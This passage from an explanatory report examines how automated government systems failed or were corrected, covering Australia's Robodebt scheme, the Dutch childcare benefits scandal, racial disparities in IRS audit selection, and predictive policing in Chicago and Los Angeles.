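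The greatest difference between these attempts and AI-run administration may be how much they depended on willing staff. RAND needed firefighters to carry its stopwatches and officials to hand over records, and one of its political scientists warned in 1969 that a bureaucracy could wreck a reform by cooperating selectively. The police department more or less did this, and most of RAND's early work there came to nothing. PPBS needed thousands of budget officers who cared about it, and didn't get them. Automation removes much of this obstacle, as Livermore warned. It still needs some willing people, as Albania's unbuilt procurement system suggests, but they are more likely to be suppliers and technicians than the officials who meet the public.

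## What official inquiries found in the Australian and Dutch benefit scandals

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government claimed money from about 433,000 people for benefit debts that it had no legal basis to raise. Over roughly the same years the Dutch tax administration, which also pays childcare allowance, wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. In both countries, software did part of the work, and people objected for years before the policy changed. Official inquiries later read internal emails and questioned ministers under oath, so it is possible to trace what happened to many of those objections.

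### How Robodebt produced false debts

Robodebt ran on fixed rules and used no machine learning. In GovTech Review's *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*, Anton van den Hengel, who directs an AI research centre in Adelaide, described the scheme as ordinary human decision-making applied at scale.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Tax records showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often the whole year, so the program used the fortnightly average instead.

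Suppose a kitchen hand earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost the job. (Amounts for Australia are in Australian dollars.) For the other 13 fortnights, they earned nothing and received a benefit of $550 a fortnight. Suppose also, to simplify the rules, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight.

- Income for the year: 13 × $2,000 = $26,000
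- Averaged income: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- Benefit lost at that income: 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425 a fortnight
- Supposed overpayment: 13 × $425 = $5,525

The kitchen hand reported every payment correctly and owes nothing. The department would also have added a 10 per cent penalty, which brings the false debt to $6,077.50.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had evidence of this problem before the scheme began. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95 per cent of the averaged debts differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

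For years before Robodebt, the department had compared tax and benefit records, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to review a file. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to contain an overpayment. They contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply pay details. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the tax figure, sometimes for work done five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. If the person did not reply, the program averaged the income and issued a debt based on the result.

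Many people didn't reply to the department's letters. It sent letters to old addresses and deliberately left off its compliance division's phone number so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent made contact. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

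### The law that parliament never debated

The Coalition government that won the 2013 election wanted to cut spending and debt. In January 2015 Scott Morrison, the new social services minister, promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Staff at the Department of Human Services proposed the scheme in this political climate. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, had advised in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation.

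In a February 2015 briefing, officials told Morrison that the plan would need a change in the law. He signed the briefing on 20 February. By 3 March, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. The final version stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. The package was expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure.

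The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, considered what would have happened if the government had asked Parliament for the law it needed. The bill would have had to change, retrospectively, the basis on which people had received benefits years before. In the overview of its report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commission said it thought the bill would "certainly have encountered parliamentary and public opposition".

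A bill would have given members of parliament and welfare groups a definite rule to argue about. They lost that chance because officials wrote a misleading document more than a year before the online system opened, not because of any software.

### 431 rulings that changed nothing

People who disputed a debt could take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace an official's decision with its own. The tribunal heard benefit cases in private at its first level, normally without the department present, and did not publish its decisions. Either side could then ask for a new hearing at a second level, where both had to attend and the tribunal usually published its decisions.

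From 2016, tribunal members began to rule that an averaged income could not prove a debt. According to Royal Commission totals cited in Kyrou (2024), *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, the tribunal's first level made 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging and around 114 that accepted it. Bill Shorten, in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, gave parliament a figure of 424 instead of 431. On either figure, the department lost on this point in nearly four out of five cases. But some of the decisions came after the government had stopped relying on averaging, so they can't all have been warnings that it ignored.

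In March 2017, the law professor Terry Carney, then a tribunal member, made one of the clearest rulings, finding that averaging was unlawful. Before deciding, he required the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submission left two of his questions unanswered and did not consider whether averaging was lawful.

The department's lawyers concluded that there were no grounds for an appeal. If so, the department should have stopped averaging, or at least told the tribunal about the ruling in later cases. Instead it followed the tribunal's order for the person concerned and kept using averaging for everyone else. It justified this by pointing out that some tribunal members still accepted averaging. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, Holmes found that those members, unlike Carney,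 had not considered the relevant law.

In May 2018 one official gave a franker reason for not appealing, saying an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". A second-level hearing would probably have produced a published ruling, which journalists and lawyers could have used to help everyone else with an averaged debt.

People were therefore repeatedly winning individual challenges while nobody in charge of the rule had to defend it. The law required the head of the Department of Social Services to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but nobody passed these ones on. A ruling against one caseworker's misjudgment may have little bearing on other files, but automation applied the same simple calculation to every averaged debt, so one public defeat could have ended the scheme. That gave the department a strong reason to avoid one.

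However, the tribunal's privacy rules predated Robodebt and would also have hidden rulings against a scheme run entirely by hand. Parliament has since replaced the tribunal. The new one must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and its president must inform ministers of systemic problems. Kyrou, who headed the old tribunal when he gave his speech, believed these requirements would have exposed Robodebt soon after Carney's ruling. He conceded that the department could still settle a case to avoid a ruling. Publication would probably have helped more than informing ministers, because ministers had already heard a great deal about averaging by March 2017.

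### Warnings from the public and from staff

In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By December, many people were reporting wrong debts in newspapers and on social media, and some had first heard of their debts from a debt collector. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the human services minister, Alan Tudge, explaining how averaging produced false debts.

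The dispute therefore reached Tudge, who had power over the rule. He made the online system easier to use and required a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income, but he did not change the averaging or the requirement that people disprove their debts. He also used information about individual benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the commission called an abuse of power. By July 2017 he knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families saw the scheme as a factor, but he did not order a full review.

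The manual step did little to stop averaging. In the three financial years from mid-2017, staff and software still used it to calculate roughly 52 to 66 per cent of debts, down from the earlier 76 per cent, though the figures are not exactly comparable. The rule allowed averaging, so the officials who checked cases under it could hardly have been expected to stop the practice.

Staff also objected. On 25 January 2017 Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, assured employees by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to Campbell that day with concerns about the programme. The commission found that Campbell failed to engage with the concerns Taylor and another whistleblower had raised. Its recommendations included genuine consultation with frontline staff before a new programme starts.

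Kristin Lumley, an official at the Department of Social Services, had doubted the legality of averaging since early 2017, but managers refused Lumley's request to seek outside legal advice. Carney's term at the tribunal ended in September 2017, and the commission found too little evidence to infer that the government had dropped him to avoid scrutiny. In April 2018, he published an article on the legal and moral problems with the debts. The article helped persuade the department to consult the law firm Clayton Utz, which advised in August 2018 that averaging of this kind was not permissible. The department paid for the advice but left it in draft. Lumley reminded managers about it in September and December, without result.

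The national ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, might have ended the scheme in 2017. Officials at the Department of Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice from the investigation, then handed it over with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The ombudsman's April report criticised technical faults but accepted that the system calculated debts accurately from the information it had. Ministers later cited the report to defend the scheme against the opposition, journalists, academics and a Senate committee that had criticised it.

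Outsiders also found it hard to believe what the department was doing. When the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford wrote about averaging in 2017, he thought the benefits agency couldn't possibly have used it that way, as he later recalled in Austaxpolicy.

### How the scheme ended

In February 2019 a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, where hearings and judgments are public. The department recalculated the debt as zero, so the court no longer needed to rule. Deanna Amato filed a second case in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaged tax data alone could not prove a debt. The two lawsuits and the prospect of a public defeat led the government to announce on 19 November that it would stop raising debts on that basis alone, which hundreds of unpublished rulings had not made it do. It then settled with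 Amato, and the court declared the evidence insufficient.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that the government asserted at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts and recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 people. The Royal Commission's overview gives the same number of people but puts the refunds at $746 million. The common figure of "over $750 million" is therefore correct for the money recovered but slightly too high for the refunds the commission reported.

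A class action settled for a further $112 million in 2021. The commission then published thousands of documents, many of them new to the claimants' lawyers. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation, according to Beach's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Many people can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 or $1,000, which should arrive by February 2027. Those who ask for an individual assessment may wait until July 2028, almost nine years after the government stopped using averaging.

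Few officials have faced consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter. The NACC first decided not to investigate, but that decision was later overturned, according to the Kyabram Free Press' *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared*. It published its findings on 11 March 2026, according to its *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026). It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services while officials prepared the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The NACC called both acts serious corrupt conduct but referred neither person for prosecution because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial, according to its *Operation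 Myrtleford*.

The government released the sealed chapter that week. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that in it Holmes had referred Morrison, later prime minister, for knowingly allowing Cabinet to be misled. The anti-corruption commission did not find him corrupt and attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. It also cleared others, including Campbell.

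### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A repayment rule that the courts upheld for years caused much of the harm in the Dutch scandal. There was also a discriminatory algorithm, which people often describe as the cause.

The tax administration used a machine-learned model to score applications for childcare allowance, and officials reviewed the ones with high scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax administration had used applicants' nationality in a discriminatory way, including in this model. (SyRI, the fraud detection system that a Dutch court stopped that year, was separate.) The score affected who had to prove their claim, but not how much a parent would have to repay after a mistake.

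The Dutch all-or-nothing rule made parents repay a whole year's allowance if they could not prove all their childcare spending. Suppose childcare costs a family 10,000 euros a year, the state covers 80 per cent, and the parents can prove only 9,900 euros of spending. A proportionate rule would reduce their allowance from 8,000 to 7,920 euros, so they would owe 80 euros. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they would owe the full 8,000.

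Officials could also pick suspects without a score. Under what they called the 80/20 approach, they acted against whole groups of parents, such as the customers of one childminding agency, and accepted the risk of pursuing some who had done nothing wrong. Parents they judged to have shown malice or gross negligence could not arrange to repay in instalments.

Parents who went to court mostly found no protection there. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) concluded that the administrative courts had helped to sustain a practice that was harsher than the law required. The courts did so until October 2019, when the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, changed its position on the all-or-nothing approach.

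Australian claimants who challenged the rule usually won, but they won in private and the department ignored the result. Dutch parents lost their challenges, which let the government point to the courts when critics complained. According to the parliamentary committee, one explanation officials gave for doing nothing was that courts had upheld long-standing practices. It seems that a government can keep a bad rule in place for years, whether its critics win or lose individual cases, as long as no one above the level of those cases has to respond.

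The committee also found that officials at the social affairs ministry had warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who hadn't known the rules. Letters about the problem began reaching the responsible minister, Lodewijk Asscher, that December. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on several hundred families whose allowance the tax administration had stopped, but the government regarded this as an isolated case it had already dealt with. Parliament meanwhile received answers that were late, incomplete or wrong.

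### What the Dutch parliament found about politicians

The 2020 inquiry blamed the legislature as well as the tax administration and the courts. Parliament had passed an inflexible law with no hardship clause, and officials worked under pressure from politicians who were too ready to see every error as fraud.

*Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law", 2024), the report of a second, broader inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives into how this could have happened, concluded that all three branches of the state had failed. The cabinet and parliament made bad laws, the agencies broke the law, and the judges did not protect people. The report also holds members of parliament and journalists responsible for driving the tougher fraud policy. Politicians and the media reinforced each other's one-sided stories about cheating.

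More political contestation would not necessarily have produced a kinder system. The Dutch public argued a great deal about benefit fraud, and for years this pushed the government towards harsher treatment. Parents who had made a mistake on a form had little part in that argument. Holmes saw something similar in Australia, where the evidence suggested that welfare fraud was minuscule, but ministers of both parties had long found it useful to talk as if it were common.

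The 2024 report does fault the use of data. It found that risk-based checks made some groups more likely to be suspected and violated their rights to privacy and equal treatment, and that agencies made things worse by sharing unsubstantiated risk scores. It warns that the same patterns persist and that such a scandal could happen again.

The Dutch cabinet resigned over its benefits scandal in January 2021. Shorten (2021), then in opposition, contrasted this with the Australian government, which had not sanctioned any minister. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because a Dutch election was due two months later and Mark Rutte stayed on as prime minister after it.

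The Dutch government has since made the opposite error, compensating at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims, according to reporting by the newspaper NRC, summarised in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Each was paid 30,000 euros or more, a total of at least 600 million euros. The government had expected to compensate several thousand parents and has compensated 44,000.

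Many parents qualified because the tax administration had supposedly stopped their allowance without a warning letter. Officials said from the start that records of such letters existed, and government auditors confirmed this in 2026. Ministers and senior officials had blocked their use, apparently because they feared another accusation of treating parents unfairly. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny NRC's account, but said nobody could give a reliable number without reassessing every file. If the account is right, leaders ignored their staff's warnings about a generous policy much as they had ignored warnings about a cruel one, and no algorithm was involved.

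### What automation added

Since politicians in both countries wanted a hard line, the useful comparison is with the same politicians working through ordinary offices.

Robodebt differed most clearly from the the earlier system in scale. Officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, and under Robodebt the department sent that many letters in a week. The plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which officers would have needed more than 43 years to review at the old rate. In four years, they would have reviewed about 80,000 files. Even if they had averaged the income in every one, they would have raised fewer than a fifth as many false debts as Robodebt did.

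Software played a smaller part in shifting the burden of proof. During the 2015 pilot, staff worked by hand and still relied on the tax figure when people didn't answer. A minister could order caseworkers to do the same indefinitely. But automation made the shift much more profitable. The expected savings depended on removing human work, and the slowest part of that work was asking employers what they had actually paid and when.

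The evidence only partly supports Livermore's worry that automation removes officials who might object. When a system averages income without an officer opening the file, no officer gets the chance to notice that the kitchen hand had no job after December. Yet many officials did notice problems. Lawyers objected before the scheme began, frontline staff objected once it was running, and people outside government published the same arguments, but the officials' superiors did not act on the objections. The online system also worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff, and the scheme still continued for years. Keeping more caseworkers might have produced more warnings, but it is doubtful that Campbell or Tudge would have acted on them.

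The Australian government stopped raising debts from averages alone once it conceded in November 2019, so the software did not keep the policy going after its critics won. The expected savings seem to have been a stronger reason to persist. The government had already included them in its budget, so giving up averaging meant finding the money elsewhere. This fits Wildavsky's argument that an objective is hard to drop once money is tied to it. Dutch agencies similarly justified fraud work with "business cases" that counted on the money they would reclaim, and the 2024 inquiry found that this encouraged them to look for fraud even where there was none.

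In the Dutch case, the repayment rule looks like the larger cause of financial ruin, and the score a cause of its unequal distribution. If officials had chosen which parents to investigate without the score, they might have picked fewer immigrants, but those parents would still have owed 8,000 euros for a 100-euro gap in their receipts. The score would still have discriminated if the rule had not existed, but a parent under suspicion would have faced some paperwork and perhaps a bill for 80 euros.

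Automation may also have helped to expose Robodebt. When thousands of people received similar letters before Christmas, journalists could see a pattern, and a law firm could bring one claim for all of them. A manual scheme that wrongly charged 20,000 people a year would have done far less harm, but it might have lasted longer. The Dutch all-or-nothing approach gives some reason to think so, since it survived for many years while the government dismissed complaints as isolated cases.

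### The limits of evidence from inquiries

Governments and parliaments set up inquiries after something has gone badly wrong, so they are unlikely to investigate a payment system that works or an automated scheme that officials quietly corrected after the first tribunal ruling. The two scandals can show how warnings go unheeded, but not how often this happens with automated systems or whether it happens less often in offices without software.

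An inquiry's instructions also shape what it finds. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had to establish how, by whom and why the government set up the scheme, so it found a great deal about individuals. The 2020 Dutch committee examined ministers and top officials. Its remit excluded lower-ranking staff, risk profiles and blacklists, so its report does not show that the risk score was free of fault. Neither inquiry was asked to estimate what would have happened without computers.

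Politics influences which inquiries take place. The Australian commission began in August 2022, three months after voters replaced the government that ran Robodebt. Its findings do not depend on the change of government, since it heard 115 witnesses and had more than 958,000 documents. But the previous government had little reason to disclose those documents, and the class action had settled without many of them.

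Political contestation eventually exposed both schemes. Journalists and opposition politicians kept asking questions, claimants went to court, and two parliaments heard the results. The process was slow, with more than two and a half years between Carney's first ruling and the end of averaging, and more than six between the 2013 warning in The Hague and the Council of State's change of mind. Carney's rulings reached almost nobody. His article led officials to seek advice, which confirmed he was right, but they then buried that advice. *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026) concludes that mainly non-legal measures may better address systemic injustice in social services.

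## Studies of policing, tax and benefit systems in use

Inquiries usually begin after a scandal, but researchers and auditors have also studied less notorious systems while agencies were still using them. Each system had a target that settled a disputed choice, and in some cases exposing that choice led the agency to revise it.

### Whom the US tax agency audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits roughly one tax return in 200. In recent years, at least 40 per cent of those audits have been of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and moderate incomes, although only about 19 per cent of taxpayers claimed it in 2014. The IRS does nearly all of these claimants' audits by post. It often withholds the refund until the audit ends, and it generally rejects the claim if the taxpayer doesn't answer in time.

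*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The study used data on about 148 million returns for 2014, 780,000 ordinary audits, and nearly 72,000 audits of taxpayers whom the IRS had picked at random between 2010 and 2014. An agency normally learns about errors only on returns it already suspected, so the researchers needed the random audits to work out what a different selection method would have found.

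The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from first names, surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose 12 per cent of taxpayers are Black, and one taxpayer has a first name that is four times as common among Black people as among others, a surname that is twice as common, and a home in a neighbourhood where Black people are three times as likely as others to live. Multiplying the starting odds of 12 to 88 by 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 gives 288 to 88, or about a 77 per cent chance that this taxpayer is Black. The calculation assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race. That isn't quite true, but the researchers got similar results using neighbourhood alone.

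They then used two methods to turn the probabilities into audit rates. The first counts an audit of this taxpayer as 0.77 of an audit of a Black person and 0.23 of an audit of somebody else. This blurs the two groups together and understates the gap. The second fits a straight line through the audit rates at different probabilities and compares its two ends. It overstates the gap, probably because people with distinctively Black names tend to be poorer, which can raise their audit rate for reasons other than race. The true gap should lie between the two estimates. The researchers checked the direction of these errors by matching tax records to about 2.5 million voter records from North Carolina, which asks voters to state their race.

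The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the earned income tax credit, but that explains only part of the gap. Among people who claimed the credit, the IRS still audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Software selects most of these returns for audit, and it does not use race.

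### What the selection software was looking for

The IRS's main program for choosing these audits, the Dependent Database, combines fixed rules with risk scores. The details are confidential, but the program's published purpose is to find people who claim credits they are not entitled to. The error often concerns whether a child lived with the claimant for more than half the year, as the rules require. Other claimants hide so much business income that they look poor enough to qualify.

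Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate selecting claimants for audit under different aims. In each simulation, they ranked claimants by one quantity and selected the top 1.45 per cent, about the real audit rate for claimants. Some rankings used a model's predictions, while others used the errors auditors had found, which no agency could know in advance.

| Basis for selecting claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
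|---|---|---|
| The IRS's real audits for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted underreported tax of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Actual underreported tax of all kinds | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The racial disparity reverses when the aim changes from finding overclaimed credits to finding all underreported tax. The claimants who underreport the most tend to have business income, and relatively few of them are Black. Mistakes about children are more common on Black claimants' returns. One likely reason is that fewer Black parents are married, and people can't claim an unmarried partner's child under the rules even if they help support that child.

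The IRS's real audits closely resemble the simulation based on predicted overclaims. This is indirect evidence that the IRS aimed to catch overclaims, which fits the program's published purpose. That aim does not explain the whole disparity, because selecting by actual overclaims produces a gap of 1.08 percentage points, and the real gap was 1.96. Poor data may account for some of the difference. Birth records more often omit the father for children claimed by Black taxpayers, so software has less information to confirm a father's claim.

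The choice of target therefore determined whether the IRS should first pursue a parent who claimed the wrong child or a trader who hid income. Cost was one reason to start with the parent. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs $369.70 on average, compared with $23.09 for other claimants. Changing the target to all underreported tax would raise the share of audits that involve such claimants from 3 to 93 per cent and make the average audit about ten times as expensive. But the average error would also rise, from $5,952 to $10,164, so the extra tax detected would far exceed the extra cost.

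The IRS would still need enough skilled examiners. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), the number of examiners who do postal audits fell by 15 per cent between 2010 and 2019, while the number who do in-person audits fell by 25 to 40 per cent. In-person audits are more common for people with higher incomes.

Politicians also had some part in the choice. Elzayn and colleagues trace the credit's high audit rate to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve its funding and the Clinton administration agreed to enforce its rules more strictly. But Congress has never required the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other errors. Americans had argued for decades about whom the IRS should pursue without knowing how much this priority affected Black taxpayers.

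### What the IRS changed

The researchers released their findings in January 2023. By September, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel had written to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's own work had validated the general findings (IRS, 2023). He promised far fewer postal audits of people claiming certain credits. The IRS had also adjusted how its risk scores used information about where children live.

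The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) reports in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the IRS division responsible for auditing the credit started 183,607 of these audits in fiscal 2023 and 86,521 the next year, a drop of 53 per cent. Its other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107, so its total hardly changed. Nearly all its planned audits still concerned people with incomes below $400,000.

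The study was probably not the only cause. In August 2022 the Treasury had told the IRS not to use new funding to raise audit rates for households below that income, which already gave managers a reason to direct audits elsewhere.

Cutting the number of audits also does not show that the IRS changed its target. If it had just halved both rates in the first row of the table, to 1.50 and 0.52 per cent, far fewer people would have received letters, but Black claimants would still have been almost three times as likely to get one. To reduce that ratio, the IRS had to change how it chose returns. It introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and planned two pilots of machine-learned models. One would be tested against the Dependent Database at finding ineligible claims. The other is meant to detect false business expenses, which is closer to what the researchers recommended.

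The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) describes another change. The IRS used to take a fixed number of returns from some streams of work, even though early filers differ from late ones. It now picks the most promising returns as they arrive.

When TIGTA reported in May 2025, the IRS had set no goal for reducing the disparity. Managers said they aimed to select people solely by their risk of breaking the rules. This criterion is less neutral than it sounds, because the simulations show that the result depends on which rules the agency considers. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

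The way the IRS measures success may also steer it back towards the same people. It counts an audit as productive if the audit changes the return. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) noted in April 2024 that this includes cases where the taxpayer never replied and the IRS rejected the claim by default. IRS research suggests that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. Because past results inform future plans, the agency could select people who don't answer letters and then count their audits as productive. GAO recommended that the IRS also calculate its results without these cases, and the IRS said in January 2025 that it planned to.

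### Tax audits in 2026

The IRS still selects returns through a patchwork of rules, scores and human judgement. Money, a personal finance publication, cites an internal document that mentions more than 100 business systems and 700 methods for finding the most valuable cases. The IRS also paid the software company Palantir $1.8 million to test three AI models for case selection, but it is unclear whether the agency will go further.

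The agency has fewer people to do this work. Its audits brought in $6.5 billion in fiscal 2025, down 35 per cent from about $10 billion the year before, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026). Hood (2026), in *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, reports that audits still fall overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers. Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* expects fewer and more targeted audits, with refundable credits remaining an easy target. A short-staffed agency will prefer the $23 audit to the $370 one, so the old priority could return without anyone announcing it.

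Outsiders would have trouble noticing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, of which 65 were too sensitive for public reporting or were exempt research projects. The list also left out several tools that help to build criminal cases. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the number of uses had reached the hundreds by September 2026, and that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. The agency's research group, which estimates taxpayers' race, lost 63 employees who worked on AI, so the IRS may find it harder to repeat the measurement that exposed the disparity.

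AI agents are now entering the process at a later stage. On 13 November 2026 Jim Clifford, an IRS official, said the agency was piloting an AI agent for possible fraud cases. The agent would organise the correspondence, summarise what the taxpayer sends back and "build a case" for an employee to decide. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026) gives the invented example of a woman who sends a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer, which the agent reduces to "address documents provided". If the employee reads only the summary, the woman can't tell whether anyone considered the letter. It is unclear from Clifford's public description whether employees will see the original pages.

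### How a crime forecast can feed on its own records

Place-based predictive policing uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, so that police can patrol there. These records have much the same problem as the IRS's. Suppose two districts have the same number of drug offences, but police have recorded 11 in one and 10 in the other. Each day the software sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded offences, where it finds and records one more. After 100 days the first district has 111 recorded offences and the second still has 10. The forecast seems more and more accurate, although both districts have the same number of offences.

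Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues analysed this feedback loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). Sending patrols to districts in proportion to their recorded crime is less extreme than always choosing the district with the most, but in their model, even a small real difference in crime between two districts eventually draws nearly all patrols to one of them. Ensign and colleagues proposed correcting for this by giving less weight to offences that police find in places they visit often. Crimes reported by residents also weaken the loop, because those records don't depend on a patrol being there.

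*To Predict and Serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, tested a predictive policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm had been published by the developers of PredPol, a commercial forecasting product. It would have directed police at Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. This was a simulation, and Oakland never used the forecasts to send out patrols. PredPol was mainly meant for crimes such as burglary and car theft, which victims usually report. Choosing which crimes to forecast is therefore a large part of setting the goal. A city that forecasts burglary has different priorities from one that forecasts drug possession or unpaid wages, even if both say they aim to reduce crime.

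### Chicago's list of people

The Chicago police made forecasts about people as well as places. In 2013 they began using the Strategic Subject List, which was meant to identify those most likely to be involved in a shooting. Early versions relied heavily on whom a person had been arrested with. Later versions gave each person a score of up to 500, and the data the city published covered nearly 400,000 people.

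The score combined the risk of shooting somebody with the risk of being shot. A young man whose friends had been killed could receive the same high score as a man planning revenge, though the first might need help moving house and the second might need police attention. Combining the two risks left open whether the city should protect or police the people on the list, so in practice individual commanders decided.

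In *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016), Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of RAND evaluated an early version of the Chicago police's list of people judged most at risk of gun violence. They compared the 426 people on the list with similar people who were not. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers had received little guidance on how to use the list, and the researchers suspected that some used it to find suspects after a shooting. The police replied that later versions were better. The predictions may have been, but officers would still have needed guidance on how to respond to them.

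Chicago's police department stopped using its risk scores in November 2019. In an advisory in January 2020, the city's inspector general criticised unreliable scores, poor training and weak controls on who could see the data, and objected that the models could penalise people for arrests that never led to a conviction. Federal grants had supported the work, and the department had no long-term plan to sustain it. Critics had objected for years, but the department dropped the scores without a public vote on whether police should score people at all.

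### Los Angeles's two programmes

Los Angeles used PredPol to mark squares of 500 by 500 feet for extra patrols. It also ran Operation LASER, which focused on violent places and people. LASER's list of "chronic offenders" was based on fixed rules simple enough to apply by hand. A person got five points for supposed gang membership and one point for each contact with the police. Six stops could therefore add more points than gang membership, and a high total gave officers a reason to stop the person again.

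The evidence on PredPol is better than the evidence on most such systems. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), by George Mohler and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in three police divisions. Officers received the algorithm's forecasts on some days and a crime analyst's on others. The algorithm's forecasts captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts', and patrols based on them were associated with a 7.4 per cent fall in crime. A later analysis of the trial by Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and Mohler found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between the two kinds of day. Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol. The trial compared the software with analysts who worked from the same kind of records, so it could not show whether both sent too many officers to the same neighbourhoods.

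The evidence for LASER was much weaker. In March 2019 the police department's inspector general found that officers had chosen people for the list inconsistently. About 44 per cent of those listed had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no arrest for a gun crime. The inspector general could not establish whether the programme reduced crime.

Michel Moore, the police chief, had already suspended the list in August 2018 and ended LASER in April 2019. A year later he also dropped PredPol, citing the pandemic's effect on the budget. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a residents' group, had sued for records and opposed both programmes at public meetings. Its campaign helped bring about the inspector general's review, so exposure clearly mattered for LASER. The effect of exposure on PredPol is harder to judge, since a budget cut lets a department drop an unpopular tool without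 conceding that the critics were right. The department kept using crime data to direct patrols.

### Predictive policing in 2025 and 2026

American police still use crime-forecasting software, although the company behind the best-known product, PredPol, closed at the end of 2023. The company had renamed itself Geolitica, and SoundThinking, which also sells patrol-planning software, took over parts of its business. No federal law bans crime forecasting by local police, and the White House's April 2025 rules on high-risk uses of AI bind federal agencies but not city police departments. The United States has around 18,000 police agencies and no national register of the software they use, so nobody has a reliable count of how many use forecasting tools. Some cities have passed surveillance laws that give councillors a say in police use of such technology.

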